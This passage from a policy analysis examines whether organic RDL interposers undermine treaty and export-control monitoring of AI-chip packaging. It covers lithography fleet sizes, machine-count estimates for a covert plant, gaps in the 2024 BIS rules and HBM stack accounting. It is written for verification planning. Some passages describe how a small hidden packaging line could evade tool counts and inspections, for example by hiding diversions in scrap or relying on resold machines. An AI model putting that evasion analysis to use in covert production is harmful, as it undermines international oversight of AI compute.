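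| Machine | Type | Finest line | Area per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon FPA-5520iV | Stepper | 0.8–1.5 µm, by version | Up to 52 × 68 mm |
| Veeco AP300 | Stepper | 0.8–2.0 µm, adjustable | Not stated |
| SUSS DSC300 Gen3 | Scanner | 2 µm | Whole wafer |
| ASML XT:260 | Scanner | 0.4 µm | 52 × 66 mm |
| Onto JetStep X500 | Panel stepper | Below 1.5 µm | 250 × 250 mm |
| CFMEE WLP2000 | Direct-write | 2 µm | No fixed field |

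### The same machines make other products

A new packaging stepper has many possible uses besides AI interposers. Veeco (2025) announced more than $35 million in orders for its lithography machines and listed uses including copper pillars, solder bumps, and both ordinary and high-density fan-out packages. The largest packaging contractor had bought several Veeco AP300s years earlier for a similar mix of work, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *VEECO's AP300 to support aggressive advanced packaging expansion*. One of Onto's wafer steppers also serves makers of LEDs and tiny mechanical sensors (DirectIndustry). ASML offers its scanner for image sensors, displays and photonics as well as packaging.

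A machine that prints solder bumps, which are tens of micrometres wide, can also print 2 µm traces if its lens can resolve them. A buyer can therefore give an honest reason for buying the machine and later use it to make a different product.

The sputtering machines that lay down the seed layer and the plating machines that grow copper on it are just as versatile. Chipmakers also use plating machines for copper pillars, phone packages and the wiring inside processors. Applied Materials makes both types of machine, while Lam Research and ACM Research make plating machines. ACM has its headquarters in California but does most of its business through Shanghai, so a count of Chinese plating machines would depend partly on Chinese records.

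Circuit-board factories also plate copper, usually on large boards in long rows of tanks. Their equipment would need much better control of copper thickness to make 2/2 µm lines, but the factories add to the number of people who know how to run the process.

### AMIES and the size of the fleet

AMIES Technology's shipments show how many lithography machines monitors might have to trace in one country. In August 2025, the Shanghai company announced that it had shipped its 500th stepper. It also claims 35% of the world market for packaging lithography machines and about 90% of the Chinese market, according to TrendForce's *AMIES Rises in China's Lithography Push, Reportedly Capturing 90% of Domestic Market* (2025).

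SMEE, China's leading state-owned lithography company, had spun off its packaging-equipment business as AMIES only six months earlier, in February 2025, according to TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026). SMEE must therefore have delivered most of the 500 machines.

It is unclear how many of the 500 machines can print 2 µm lines. AMIES says its current packaging machine has high resolution and very large exposure fields, handles warped wafers, and suits work ranging from flip-chip bumps to 2.5D packages. Older machines may print much coarser lines. The company's SEMI profile, *上海芯上微装科技股份有限公司*, also mentions displays and compound semiconductors, so some of the 500 may never have gone to a packaging plant.

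The market shares are harder to interpret because TrendForce does not say whether they refer to machines or revenue. If SMEE had made 35% of all packaging steppers ever sold, the worldwide total would be about 1,400. SMEE's share was probably smaller in earlier years, which would make the true total larger.

Other companies' figures cover different mixtures of machines. Canon's *First Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports sales of 34 i-line machines in three months and forecasts 169 for the full year, but it does not separate packaging models from chip-factory models. The summary of CFMEE's draft prospectus, HKEX's *概要*, puts the company's total deliveries at about 2,900 machines. Most of these make circuit boards, and even the finest circuit-board model prints 4 µm lines. From 2023 to 2025, CFMEE sold 1,133 circuit-board machines and 142 semiconductor machines, but the 142 include machines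 for making masks and displays.

Machines are also resold, so a maker's original sales record may name a company that no longer has the machine. Moov's *AP300* page, on a marketplace for used equipment, listed three of the Veeco steppers. One listing describes a machine with a 2.0 µm lens and a kit for warped 200 and 300 millimetre wafers, which is close to what an interposer maker would want. The machine in another listing, *VEECO / ULTRATECH AP300*, appears to have been used for solder bumps. Canon sells refurbished machines itself, partly to reduce the risks of installation by third parties (Canon's *Lithography Systems and Solutions*).

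### How many machines a million chips would need

The estimate in this section is original. It combines published machine speeds with assumptions about yield and downtime. It uses Trainium3 as the example, with two interposers per package and six copper layers per interposer.

1. A million packages need 2 million interposers.
2. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 interposers the size of one reticle, so the plant needs about 33,300 wafers.
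3. Each layer takes two exposures, one for the vias in the polymer and one for the traces in the resist. Six layers take 12, which makes 400,000 wafer exposures.
4. At 80 wafers an hour, one machine would finish in 5,000 hours, or about seven months without a pause.

The speed comes from SUSS's *DSC300 Gen3* datasheet, which gives more than 90 wafers an hour at a light dose of 400 millijoules per square centimetre and more than 80 at 1,000. SUSS's web page, *DSC300 Gen3 Projection Scanner*, lists a lower speed of more than 80 wafers an hour at the 400-millijoule dose. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260*, that machine processes 270 wafers an hour, up to four times as many as existing machines, which implies about 68 for those.

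Real production is slower because some interposers fail, machines need repairs and engineers repeat bad exposures. The central case in the table below assumes that 70% of interposers work and that each machine is productive for 60% of the year. The cautious case lowers both figures to 50%, assumes only 30 wafers an hour to allow for warped wafers that are slow to align, and adds two exposures for the pads and solder bumps.

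The same method works for plating. Faraday's law gives the speed at which copper grows:

growth rate = current density × 63.5 ÷ (2 × 96,485 × 8.96)

Here 63.5 is the mass of a mole of copper in grams, 96,485 is the charge of a mole of electrons in coulombs, and 8.96 is copper's density in grams per cubic centimetre. Depositing each copper ion takes two electrons. A current of 20 milliamperes per square centimetre deposits 0.44 µm a minute, so 4 µm of copper takes about nine minutes. With three minutes for wetting and rinsing, each plating cell handles five wafers an hour, and a machine with eight cells handles 40. In the cautious case, the current is half as large and the machine also plates the pads and bumps.

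| | Central case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 47,600 | 66,700 |
| Exposures per wafer | 12 | 14 |
| Exposure speed, wafers per hour | 80 | 30 |
| **Lithography machines needed** | **1.4, so 2** | **7.1, so 8** |
| Platings per wafer | 6 | 8 |
| Plating speed, wafers per hour | 40 | 23 |
| **Plating machines needed** | **1.4, so 2** | **5.3, so 6** |

Sputtering adds little. At an assumed 30 wafers an hour, two machines could deposit all the seed layers in the central case.

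Other kinds of lithography machine change the number needed, but not by enough to make counting easy. Under the central assumptions, one ASML scanner could print interposers for about 2.5 million packages a year. CFMEE doesn't publish an hourly speed for the WLP2000, but at only 10 wafers an hour, the plant would need 11 machines, costing RMB 165 million to 220 million in total. On panels that each hold about 250 interposers, three machines would be enough at 10 panels an hour.

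Larger interposers take more machine time. If each of the million chips had a nine-layer interposer of 2,700 square millimetres, only 16 would fit on a wafer and each wafer would need 18 exposures. The lithography work would rise 2.8-fold, and the plant would need four machines in the central case and about 20 in the cautious one.

A secret programme might also be much smaller than a million chips. In the central case, 100,000 packages like Trainium3 would occupy one machine for about seven weeks. The operator could do the work on a line that made phone packages for the rest of the year, without buying a lithography machine.

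The estimate's greatest weakness is its reliance on brochure speeds. FACTA's *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン／秘策は先端半導体装置「NIL」／開発に足掛け10年* (2026) describes Canon as building a monopoly in a machine that AI chips require, and links a Canon product to a bottleneck in TSMC's expansion in 2024. Saroha likewise calls lithography a strategic bottleneck for advanced packaging. If steppers could hold up TSMC, they may run slower in practice than their brochure speeds, or the best models may be scarcer than the total fleet suggests.

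But TSMC wanted to add a lot of capacity quickly, with high yield and machines that matched its existing lines. A secret plant could accept older machines and discard more of its interposers. Even if it needed ten times as many lithography machines as in the central case, the total would be 14, less than 3% of the number AMIES had delivered by August 2025.

### The effect of a small counting error

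Suppose inspectors accounted for 99% of those 500 machines. That would be a very good result for equipment that companies have bought, moved, resold and scrapped over many years. The five missing machines could still make interposers for 3.7 million Trainium-like packages a year in the central case, or 700,000 in the cautious one.

Most of the missing machines would probably turn out to be scrap, spare parts or errors in the records, so they would not prove cheating either. Inspectors would have to investigate each one, and a government with something to hide could offer the same explanations.

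Counting works better for equipment that a plant needs in large numbers or that has hardly any other use. A plant doesn't need many lithography machines for 2 µm lines, and these machines have other uses. There are few enough makers for monitors to question them all, but even complete answers would give monitors only a list of machines and little idea of what each had printed.

Inspectors could learn more about how the tools are used at plants that a country has declared. Canon's stepper can run software that follows GEM, an industry standard for exchanging data between a machine and a factory's computers. Inspectors could compare the number of exposures in a machine's log with the plant's reported output. If a plant said it made single-layer phone packages but exposed each wafer 12 times, inspectors would have reason to look more closely. The log would be useful only if the operator could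 not alter it, and an undeclared plant would not share its log.

### What could narrow the search

The obvious filters, resolution and field size, would remove most of CFMEE's circuit-board machines and some old bump steppers, but little of Canon's packaging range, because even the basic model prints fine enough lines over a large enough field. Monitors would also need to know each machine's lens and options, since an AP300 with a 2.0 µm lens, like the one on Moov, could have the same name as a version limited to coarser lines.

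Lists of customers may be more useful than lists of machines. CFMEE had few enough packaging customers between 2023 and early 2026 for inspectors to visit every one. The exact number is uncertain, because its prospectus gives nine in the summary and 16 in the business chapter, HKEX's *業務*. Resale and distributors would add some buyers, but distributors accounted for only about 4% of CFMEE's revenue in 2025.

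Service records could show where a machine is now. Steppers need lamps, alignment and repairs, and the maker's engineers know which customers ask for them. CFMEE says it keeps electronic records of its equipment's configuration changes and maintenance history. But its maintenance revenue in 2025 was RMB 84 million, about RMB 29,000 for each machine it had delivered. Some machines were still under warranty, but others may receive little service from the company. A plant trying to stay hidden could also train its own technicians and buy spare machines for parts.

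Inspection machines are another possible signal, because a packager has to find defects before it bonds expensive chips. In March 2026, Onto Innovation launched a machine that detects defects as small as 150 nanometres (Onto Innovation, 2026). A leading HBM maker had already chosen it for HBM4, so these machines also go to memory factories. An interposer with 2 µm lines does not need such fine detection, and a secret plant could use slower microscopes and electrical tests.

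Curing ovens may have a narrower market. YES, an American equipment company, describes its VertaCure ovens as the most widely adopted for high-volume 2.5D packaging. A large order from a company with no known interposer business would be worth investigating. But an oven is much easier to replace than a stepper, and a packager could use one that heats less uniformly if it accepted more warpage and lower yield.

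#### Photosensitive polymers

One advantage of tracking materials rather than machines is that the plant has to keep buying them. A few mostly Japanese chemical companies supply much of the market for the specialised photosensitive polymers used between the copper layers. These polymers come as liquids that usually need cold storage and expire, so a plant cannot easily buy ten years' supply before an agreement begins.

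The quantities are small, however. If each coat used 10 millilitres, six coats on 47,600 wafers a year would take about 2,900 litres, enough to fill around 14 drums of 200 litres each. Chipmakers also use these polymers as protective coatings, and phone-chip packagers use them for coarser wiring, so an existing customer could hide the extra purchase in a larger order.

Photoresists are an even weaker signal. The SUSS datasheet shows 2 µm lines in a resist from the Japanese company TOK, but similar resists are used for many kinds of bumping and plating. A supplier might notice an unusual product grade or a sudden increase in orders, but it would have trouble telling whether the cause was a new AI line or a new phone contract.

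#### Machines that bond the chips

Bonding machines are most closely tied to the finished accelerator, because an inspector who finds one working on AI chips will find the chips there too. Many use thermocompression, which presses each chip into place while heating its bumps.

A million Trainium-like packages need 6 million placements, 2 million for compute dies and 4 million for HBM stacks. Six bonders could do this in a year, assuming each places 200 an hour and is productive 60% of the time. The memory makers do far more bonding, because 4 million stacks of twelve DRAM dies need about 48 million bonds. The packager's bonders would therefore be a small part of the market for thermocompression machines, which Saroha values at about $850 million in 2025.

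South Korean companies such as Hanmi Semiconductor, SEMES and Hanwha Semitech are important suppliers of bonders, according to TrendForce. If the monitored country imported all its bonders, these companies' exports would provide a useful check. The check would be weaker if the country had its own supplier or if a memory factory passed a few machines to a packager.

Purchases of several tools and materials together would be much stronger evidence of AI-chip packaging than a count of any one. Few phone-chip packagers would have reason to buy a 2 µm lithography machine, fine-line polymer and HBM bonders in the same year. But if one company made the interposers and another bonded the chips, neither would buy all three. Monitors would then need to track interposers shipped from one to the other, and blank interposers look much less suspicious than AI processors.

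### Who would report the sales

An agreement could require every equipment maker to disclose its customers. Japan could check Canon's sales, the United States could check Veeco's and Onto's, and European governments could check those of ASML, SUSS and EV Group. These records would help count the tools in a country that imports its packaging machines.

Sales reports would reveal much less about China. If AMIES's market-share claim is correct, foreign companies' reports would cover only about a tenth of the new packaging lithography machines sold there. AMIES would have to report the rest, but it came from a state-owned company and operates in the country under inspection. If the government wanted a secret packaging plant, it could order the machines from AMIES and have the company falsify its sales report.

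The company's history would also make an audit harder. TrendForce reports that SMEE moved its chip-factory lithography business to another company, Yuliangsheng, and its packaging equipment to AMIES. AMIES also took full ownership of a former SMEE subsidiary. Inspectors might have to trace the 500 machines through several sets of accounts and service files, some of which predate AMIES.

CFMEE discloses more because its shares are listed in Shanghai and, since June 2026, in Hong Kong. It publishes annual unit sales, prices and revenue by destination. Mainland China accounted for 80.5% of its revenue in 2025. TrendForce notes that AMIES could eventually list its shares too. If it did, it would probably have to disclose similar figures.

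Public accounts would still be too coarse to reveal a small diversion. CFMEE made 581 machines at its main plant in 2025 and sold 536 across the company, a difference of at least 45. This gap has an ordinary explanation, since production and customer acceptance can take many months, and most of the machines were for circuit boards. But it was several times the number of lithography machines in even the cautious case.

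Declared factory capacity would not be a reliable upper limit on output either. The same plant had a design capacity of 330 machines for that year and produced 76% more. The local authority attributed the difference to changes in the production lines and better efficiency, and found no unauthorised expansion. CFMEE says in the HKEX filing that assembly depends little on large specialised machinery. Inspectors therefore could not work out maximum output by counting a few large machines.

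Inspectors could compare sales of machines with purchases of important parts. A direct-write machine needs a precise moving stage, light sources and a pattern generator, which is often a chip covered with thousands of tiny mirrors. If CFMEE bought pattern generators for 100 more machines than it reported, inspectors could ask where they went. This would work best for imported parts, because the supplier's government could check the shipments. CFMEE says it has brought most of its key subsystems and core components under its own control, which leaves fewer foreign supplier records to compare.

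## What treaty proposals and export rules assume about packaging

Under proposals for an international AI agreement, monitors would mostly track chips, with chipmaking machines as a secondary target. The proposals include packaging among the steps that are easy to monitor, because so few plants do it. US export rules have used some similar measures since 2024, including a limited count of the memory stacks entering and leaving packaging plants.

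### What the proposals would monitor

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which monitors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers outside this system and halt production at any chip factory that monitors can't track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today because the world has only a handful of chip factories, packaging facilities, HBM producers and suppliers of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest transistors. The plan therefore relies on TSMC's hold on CoWoS packaging, as well as on concentration in the other three areas.

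Chips diverted at the packaging stage would weaken the rest of the proposed scheme. The proposal argues that monitors need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins, as long as no new chips escape. Otherwise monitors would have to keep searching, and the proposal treats this search as its least reliable part. A small cluster would be hard to spot, because 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

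Scher, Abecassis and colleagues include packaging in their draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and keeps any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared facilities. Monitors would track the fabrication of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production would stop at any site where monitors could not track it.

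The limit of 16 H100s also applies to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes. Nine Trainium3 packages, with 144 gigabytes each, would exceed it, so even a very small leak would be a violation.

The draft also covers AI chip manufacturing equipment, which it defines to include advanced-packaging machines. Any sale or transfer of this equipment between members would need the consent of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China.

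Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review a wider range of methods. Under a chain of custody, firms would document each transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would visit chip factories, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories, and a central verifier would keep a register of key production sites. Scher and Thiergart think monitors could probably prevent covert chip production for years, but say this depends partly on "whether alternative chip production pathways become viable". An organic interposer is a partial alternative of this kind because it replaces only one production step.

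Earlier proposals seldom addressed packaging separately. Koopmanschap and Barten sort eight proposals' measures for new chips into eleven categories, none specific to packaging. Three of the proposals include inspections of chip factories, and two include export controls on the factories' equipment.

### The argument for watching packaging plants

None of these works sets out the whole argument for packaging, which depends on three claims: that few sites can package AI chips, that no other method could replace theirs at scale, and that anyone who builds a new site has to buy equipment that monitors can trace.

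#### Few sites can package AI chips

This is still true of plants that have already shipped accelerators. But ASE, SPIL, Amkor and JCET could probably learn to package accelerators with organic interposers, so an agreement would also have to cover their plants in at least Taiwan, South Korea and China.

Inspectors could manage a list of that length. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It would be harder to know whether the list is complete, especially if display or circuit-board companies begin to make interposers on panels. Their plants would never handle an AI chip, so inspectors looking for AI chips would have no reason to visit them.

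#### No substitute exists at scale

Amazon's Trainium chips show that a designer can replace the silicon interposer with an organic one, but TSMC makes their organic interposers too. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore still right that no alternative matches TSMC's scale or yield.

A group that wanted to break an agreement would not need to match either. Suppose it wanted 10,000 packages like Trainium3, with two interposers each, and only 30% of its interposers worked. At 60 interposers per wafer, it would have to process about 1,100 wafers. One lithography machine could expose them in roughly twelve days, given the speed and downtime in the earlier estimate's central case. If the group attached the chips last, it would not lose any chips to bad interposers.

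Low yield in bonding would do much more harm than low yield in the wiring. If half the bonded packages failed, the group would need 40,000 compute dies and 80,000 memory stacks, instead of 20,000 and 40,000, to get its 10,000 packages. TSMC's yield advantage is therefore an obstacle at the bonding step, where failures destroy scarce parts, but it matters little for the wiring.

#### New capacity needs traceable equipment

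Organic interposers weaken this claim the most, because a plant that makes them needs only a few machines, all of common types. A silicon interposer plant would be easier to notice because it also needs deep silicon etchers, which have fewer uses.

The draft by Scher and colleagues also covers equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips" but leaves the full list to an annex, and that list would be hard to define. If the annex listed every stepper that can print 2-micrometre lines, a contractor in China or Taiwan would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to buy one for phone packages. If it listed only machines sold for AI packaging, a buyer could state another purpose. The draft does not restrict members from transferring equipment for other advanced chips to each other, so it would allow the sale, and the buyer could later use the machine for AI packaging.

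Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances the fabrication of AI chips or their components. That might slow work on finer polymer lines and on panels, but it would not remove existing processes, and lines of 2 micrometres are enough for HBM3E.

### An interposer is useless without chips

Supporters of the proposals can reasonably reply that a secret plant making polymer and copper interposers cannot produce accelerators by itself. Its owner also needs processor dies and HBM, which come from very few places. Scher and colleagues say that TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. If monitors account for every die and memory stack, spare interposers do not increase the world's supply of accelerators.

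The plants that can bond HBM are also mostly large and well known. Their customers and expansion plans are public, and they package thousands of ordinary products, so a contractor that diverted AI chips would risk a much larger legitimate business. A government that joined an agreement could require these plants to admit inspectors.

The reply is weaker for a country that makes its own dies and memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips. If a Chinese factory made the processors, CXMT the memory and a contractor such as JCET the interposers, no foreign company would see any of the parts. The processors and memory would still be difficult to make, since CXMT can barely make HBM2E. Organic wiring would remove the need for a silicon interposer, which is probably the easiest of the three to obtain.

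Existing stocks of loose dies and memory stacks could also be a problem. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to find and register their clusters of AI chips, but loose parts are not a cluster. Without a separate inventory of these parts on the first day, a member could package them later, and monitors would have no initial count to compare against.

### What the December 2024 export rule covers

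Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad, so they do less than a treaty would, but they show how regulators define packaging equipment in writing. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the most detailed example, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, in December 2024.

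The rule places strict controls on two kinds of machine used to make through-silicon vias, the vertical copper connections that run through silicon. The first etches the holes, and is controlled if it can make them at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. A hole 10 micrometres wide through a 100-micrometre silicon interposer just meets the depth condition, and would take about 14 minutes to etch at 7 micrometres a minute. The second removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the copper shows.

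An RDL interposer needs neither machine. The tools that it does need get much lighter treatment or none:

| Tool | Needed for an RDL interposer | Treatment in the December 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Etcher for deep holes in silicon | No | Licence required for China |
| Etcher that exposes the copper from the back | No | Licence required for China |
| Stepper or scanner for lines finer than 2.5 µm | Yes | Light control, no licence for China on destination alone |
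| Laser direct-write machine finer than 2.5 µm | Yes, if it replaces the stepper | Same light control |
| Magnetically enhanced sputtering machine with load locks | Often, for the seed layer | Same light control |
| Copper plating machine | Yes | No specific entry, although cobalt plating has one |

The strict lithography controls apply to machines that print much finer lines than packaging machines do. The Bureau calculates a machine's finest line as 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture and sets the limit at 45 nanometres. For Canon's basic packaging stepper, with a wavelength of 365 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.15, the formula gives about 608 nanometres, more than thirteen times the limit.

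The control on lithography machines is easy to apply. It covers any wafer stepper or scanner that can print a pattern finer than 2.5 micrometres or that uses light with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, including every machine that uses the 365-nanometre lamp line. Treaty drafters could borrow this definition, but it would also cover nearly all the lithography machines in ordinary chip factories.

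The rules are stricter for certain Chinese companies. The Bureau's Entity List names firms that need licences for American goods, and a "Footnote 5" marks those that the Bureau links to advanced chip production. For these firms, the light category becomes a real restriction. It can cover foreign-made machines, because the Bureau presumes that any machine containing a chip depends on US technology. But the rule exempts foreign-made machines in the light category if they are exported from a group of close partners that includes Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. Canon, SUSS and ASML can therefore ship packaging lithography machines from home unless their own governments object. The rule also formally covers some sales within China, but US officials have little means of enforcing it when a Chinese toolmaker supplies a Chinese packager.

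The Bureau has also had trouble separating packaging tools from chip-factory tools. One of its controls, on supplies for Chinese toolmakers, used to apply only to "front-end" equipment, which makes the chips themselves. The Bureau dropped that condition in the December rule, partly because a toolmaker could buy parts supposedly for packaging machines and use them in front-end ones. Treaty monitors would face the same overlap, though they would worry about diversion from phones to AI chips.

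### Memory controls that ignore the interposer

The December 2024 rule controls HBM itself as well as tools. It applies to any stack with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included all the HBM in production at the time. Sending such a stack to China on its own requires a licence. Once a packager has joined the stack to a processor, other rules apply, based mainly on the processor's speed.

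The definition does not mention interposers or line widths, and it covers memory whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. SPHBM4 would clearly qualify. Even at its slowest speed, 1,434 gigabytes per second, a stack would have to occupy more than 717 square millimetres, nearly the size of a full reticle, to fall outside the definition. Stacks on a logic die also count if that die serves as the control interface, so using a custom base die like Marvell's would probably not exempt a stack.

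The controls on silicon etchers also matter more for HBM than for interposers. A packager can do without these machines by switching to polymer, but a memory maker still needs them because every HBM stack contains through-silicon vias. The Bureau gives HBM as its example of a chip that requires them.

### Packaging contractors as witnesses

A chip foundry can't always tell how a die it ships will be used. The same die might be packaged alone in a small package or beside others in an AI accelerator. The packaging contractor knows which, because it sees all the parts together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, makes use of this knowledge.

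The rule presumes that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption in several ways, such as sending the die to a contractor on the Bureau's approved list, which then confirms that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. From 2027 the limit will be higher for packages without HBM, so the contractor's report of whether a package contains HBM will also matter.

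Organic interposers make no difference to this system. The Bureau approves companies regardless of the wiring they use, and a polymer interposer does not change a chip's transistor count. A foundry that uses an unlisted contractor can't rely on this exemption, so owning the right steppers does not help a new, unknown packager.

The system has two limits as a model for a treaty. It relies on contractors to report honestly, whereas a treaty between rivals would need inspectors to check the reports. It also works through foundries that want to stay on good terms with the United States, and a Chinese foundry that already operates without US licences has no reason to ask its packager for a transistor count.

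### Changes in 2026

US policy changes in 2026 have mostly concerned finished chips and the machines that make transistors. In January, the Bureau began case-by-case reviews of some applications to sell AI chips to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The policy covers only chips that are already on sale in the United States and fall below certain performance thresholds. If China can buy more finished accelerators legally, it has somewhat less reason to package its own in secret, though a treaty that halted those sales would restore the incentive.

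Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes government plans to close loopholes in the controls on parts for chipmaking machines. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that addresses the same problem, would align US controls with those of allies and names CXMT, Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC among the firms of concern. A June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists chokepoint parts such as electrostatic chucks, deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers.

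These proposals focus on factories for advanced chips, but strict controls on precise optics and lasers could also slow Chinese makers of packaging tools. A packaging stepper with a mercury lamp needs precise optics, though not a deep-ultraviolet source, and a direct-write machine may need a laser. The effect would depend on how regulators define these parts and how many of them Chinese suppliers already make.

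The December 2024 rule included a temporary licence that lets companies from the United States and allied countries keep using sites in China to make certain products for customers elsewhere. The rule set this licence to expire for HBM on December 31, 2026. Unless the Bureau has extended it, companies that send HBM to packaging plants in China will then need ordinary licences or a narrow exception that requires them to account for the stacks.

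### Counting memory stacks

That exception, called License Exception HBM, is the closest existing model for stack accounting under a treaty. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or an allied country. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site, with no distributors involved.

If a company from the United States or an allied country runs the packaging site, the site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the result to the right designer. Any other site has to return the finished packages to the exporter, which then checks that the number of stacks inside matches the number it sent. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to that designer or site. If it can't, it must report the quantities,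 the dates and the names of those involved to the Bureau within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The Bureau expected only about ten such reports a year.

The exception covers only memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A full-speed HBM2E stack of about 10 by 11 millimetres delivers 3.7, so neither it nor anything newer would qualify. The finished chips must also generally stay below the performance levels at which the United States restricts AI processors. The model therefore comes from a less sensitive trade than the one a treaty would have to monitor.

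The same method would work for any accelerator. At each packaging plant, monitors would check that:

stacks delivered = stacks in packages shipped + stacks in stock + stacks in scrap

A tolerance of 1% would be too loose. If a plant received 4 million stacks for a million packages like Trainium3, 40,000 could go missing without exceeding that tolerance. Those stacks would be enough for 10,000 more packages with a total of 1.44 million gigabytes of memory, which is 1,125 times the limit for an undeclared cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Memory stacks are expensive and come from only three companies, so monitors could reasonably ask for a serial number on each one and an explanation for every loss.

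Scrap would be the obvious place to hide a diversion, because bonding sometimes fails and a plant could report good packages as failures. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats a broken AI chip as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. If monitors applied the same rule to failed packages and loose stacks, the plant would have to show them the scrap.

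Inspectors could also compare the number of memory stacks a plant uses with the number of compute dies. Each Trainium3 package takes two compute dies and four stacks, so a plant that used 2 million dies should have used 4 million stacks. If it used only 3.9 million, it would have to explain the difference. The plant could hide a diversion from this comparison only if two stacks went missing for every die.

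### Three ways to monitor packaging

Monitors could combine stack accounting with site inspections and tool counts, but organic interposers affect the three very differently.

| Method | What monitors need | Effect of organic interposers |
|---|---|---|
| Count tools | Sales, resale and service records | Large: the plant no longer needs silicon etchers, and its other machines are common |
| Inspect declared sites | Access to packaging plants, their stock and their records | Moderate: more companies to visit, and possibly panel makers |
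| Account for HBM stacks | Reports from three memory makers and every packager that receives HBM | Very small: each accelerator needs the same stacks on either interposer |

Site inspections have a long history in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections for thirteen years. Inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants around the clock, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them, all without having to enter the plants.

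Watching the gates would reveal much less at a packaging plant than at a missile plant, because an accelerator package fits in one hand and may leave in the same kind of box as a network chip. Scher and colleagues recognise that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. Inspectors would therefore need to enter the plant, audit its stock and open or X-ray a sample of packages. Contractors would object, because the same building holds many customers' unreleased products. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles of this kind out of their analysis.

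Inspections also work only at sites that monitors know about. An undeclared plant could make interposers, and even bond chips, without being inspected. Stack accounting helps most in this case, because the plant could not keep going for long without memory. If every stack has a known destination, the plant has no memory to put on its interposers. When stacks are missing, monitors can use the number missing to estimate how many accelerators they might be looking for, and tool records become more useful for finding leads.

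Stack accounting has gaps too. It fails if a memory maker under-reports its output, so inspectors would have to audit the HBM factories. It also misses HBM that a member makes in secret and accelerators that use ordinary DRAM. These accelerators would have much less bandwidth, but inspectors might overlook them because Scher and colleagues name large HBM capacity as one of the main ways to recognise an AI chip. SPHBM4 would also give monitors many more deliveries to check.

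For the first few years of an agreement, leaks from packaging might matter less than the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The 10,000 packages in the example above would add about 1% to that number. But existing chips wear out and become outdated, while a hidden packaging line with a supply of dies and memory could keep producing new ones.
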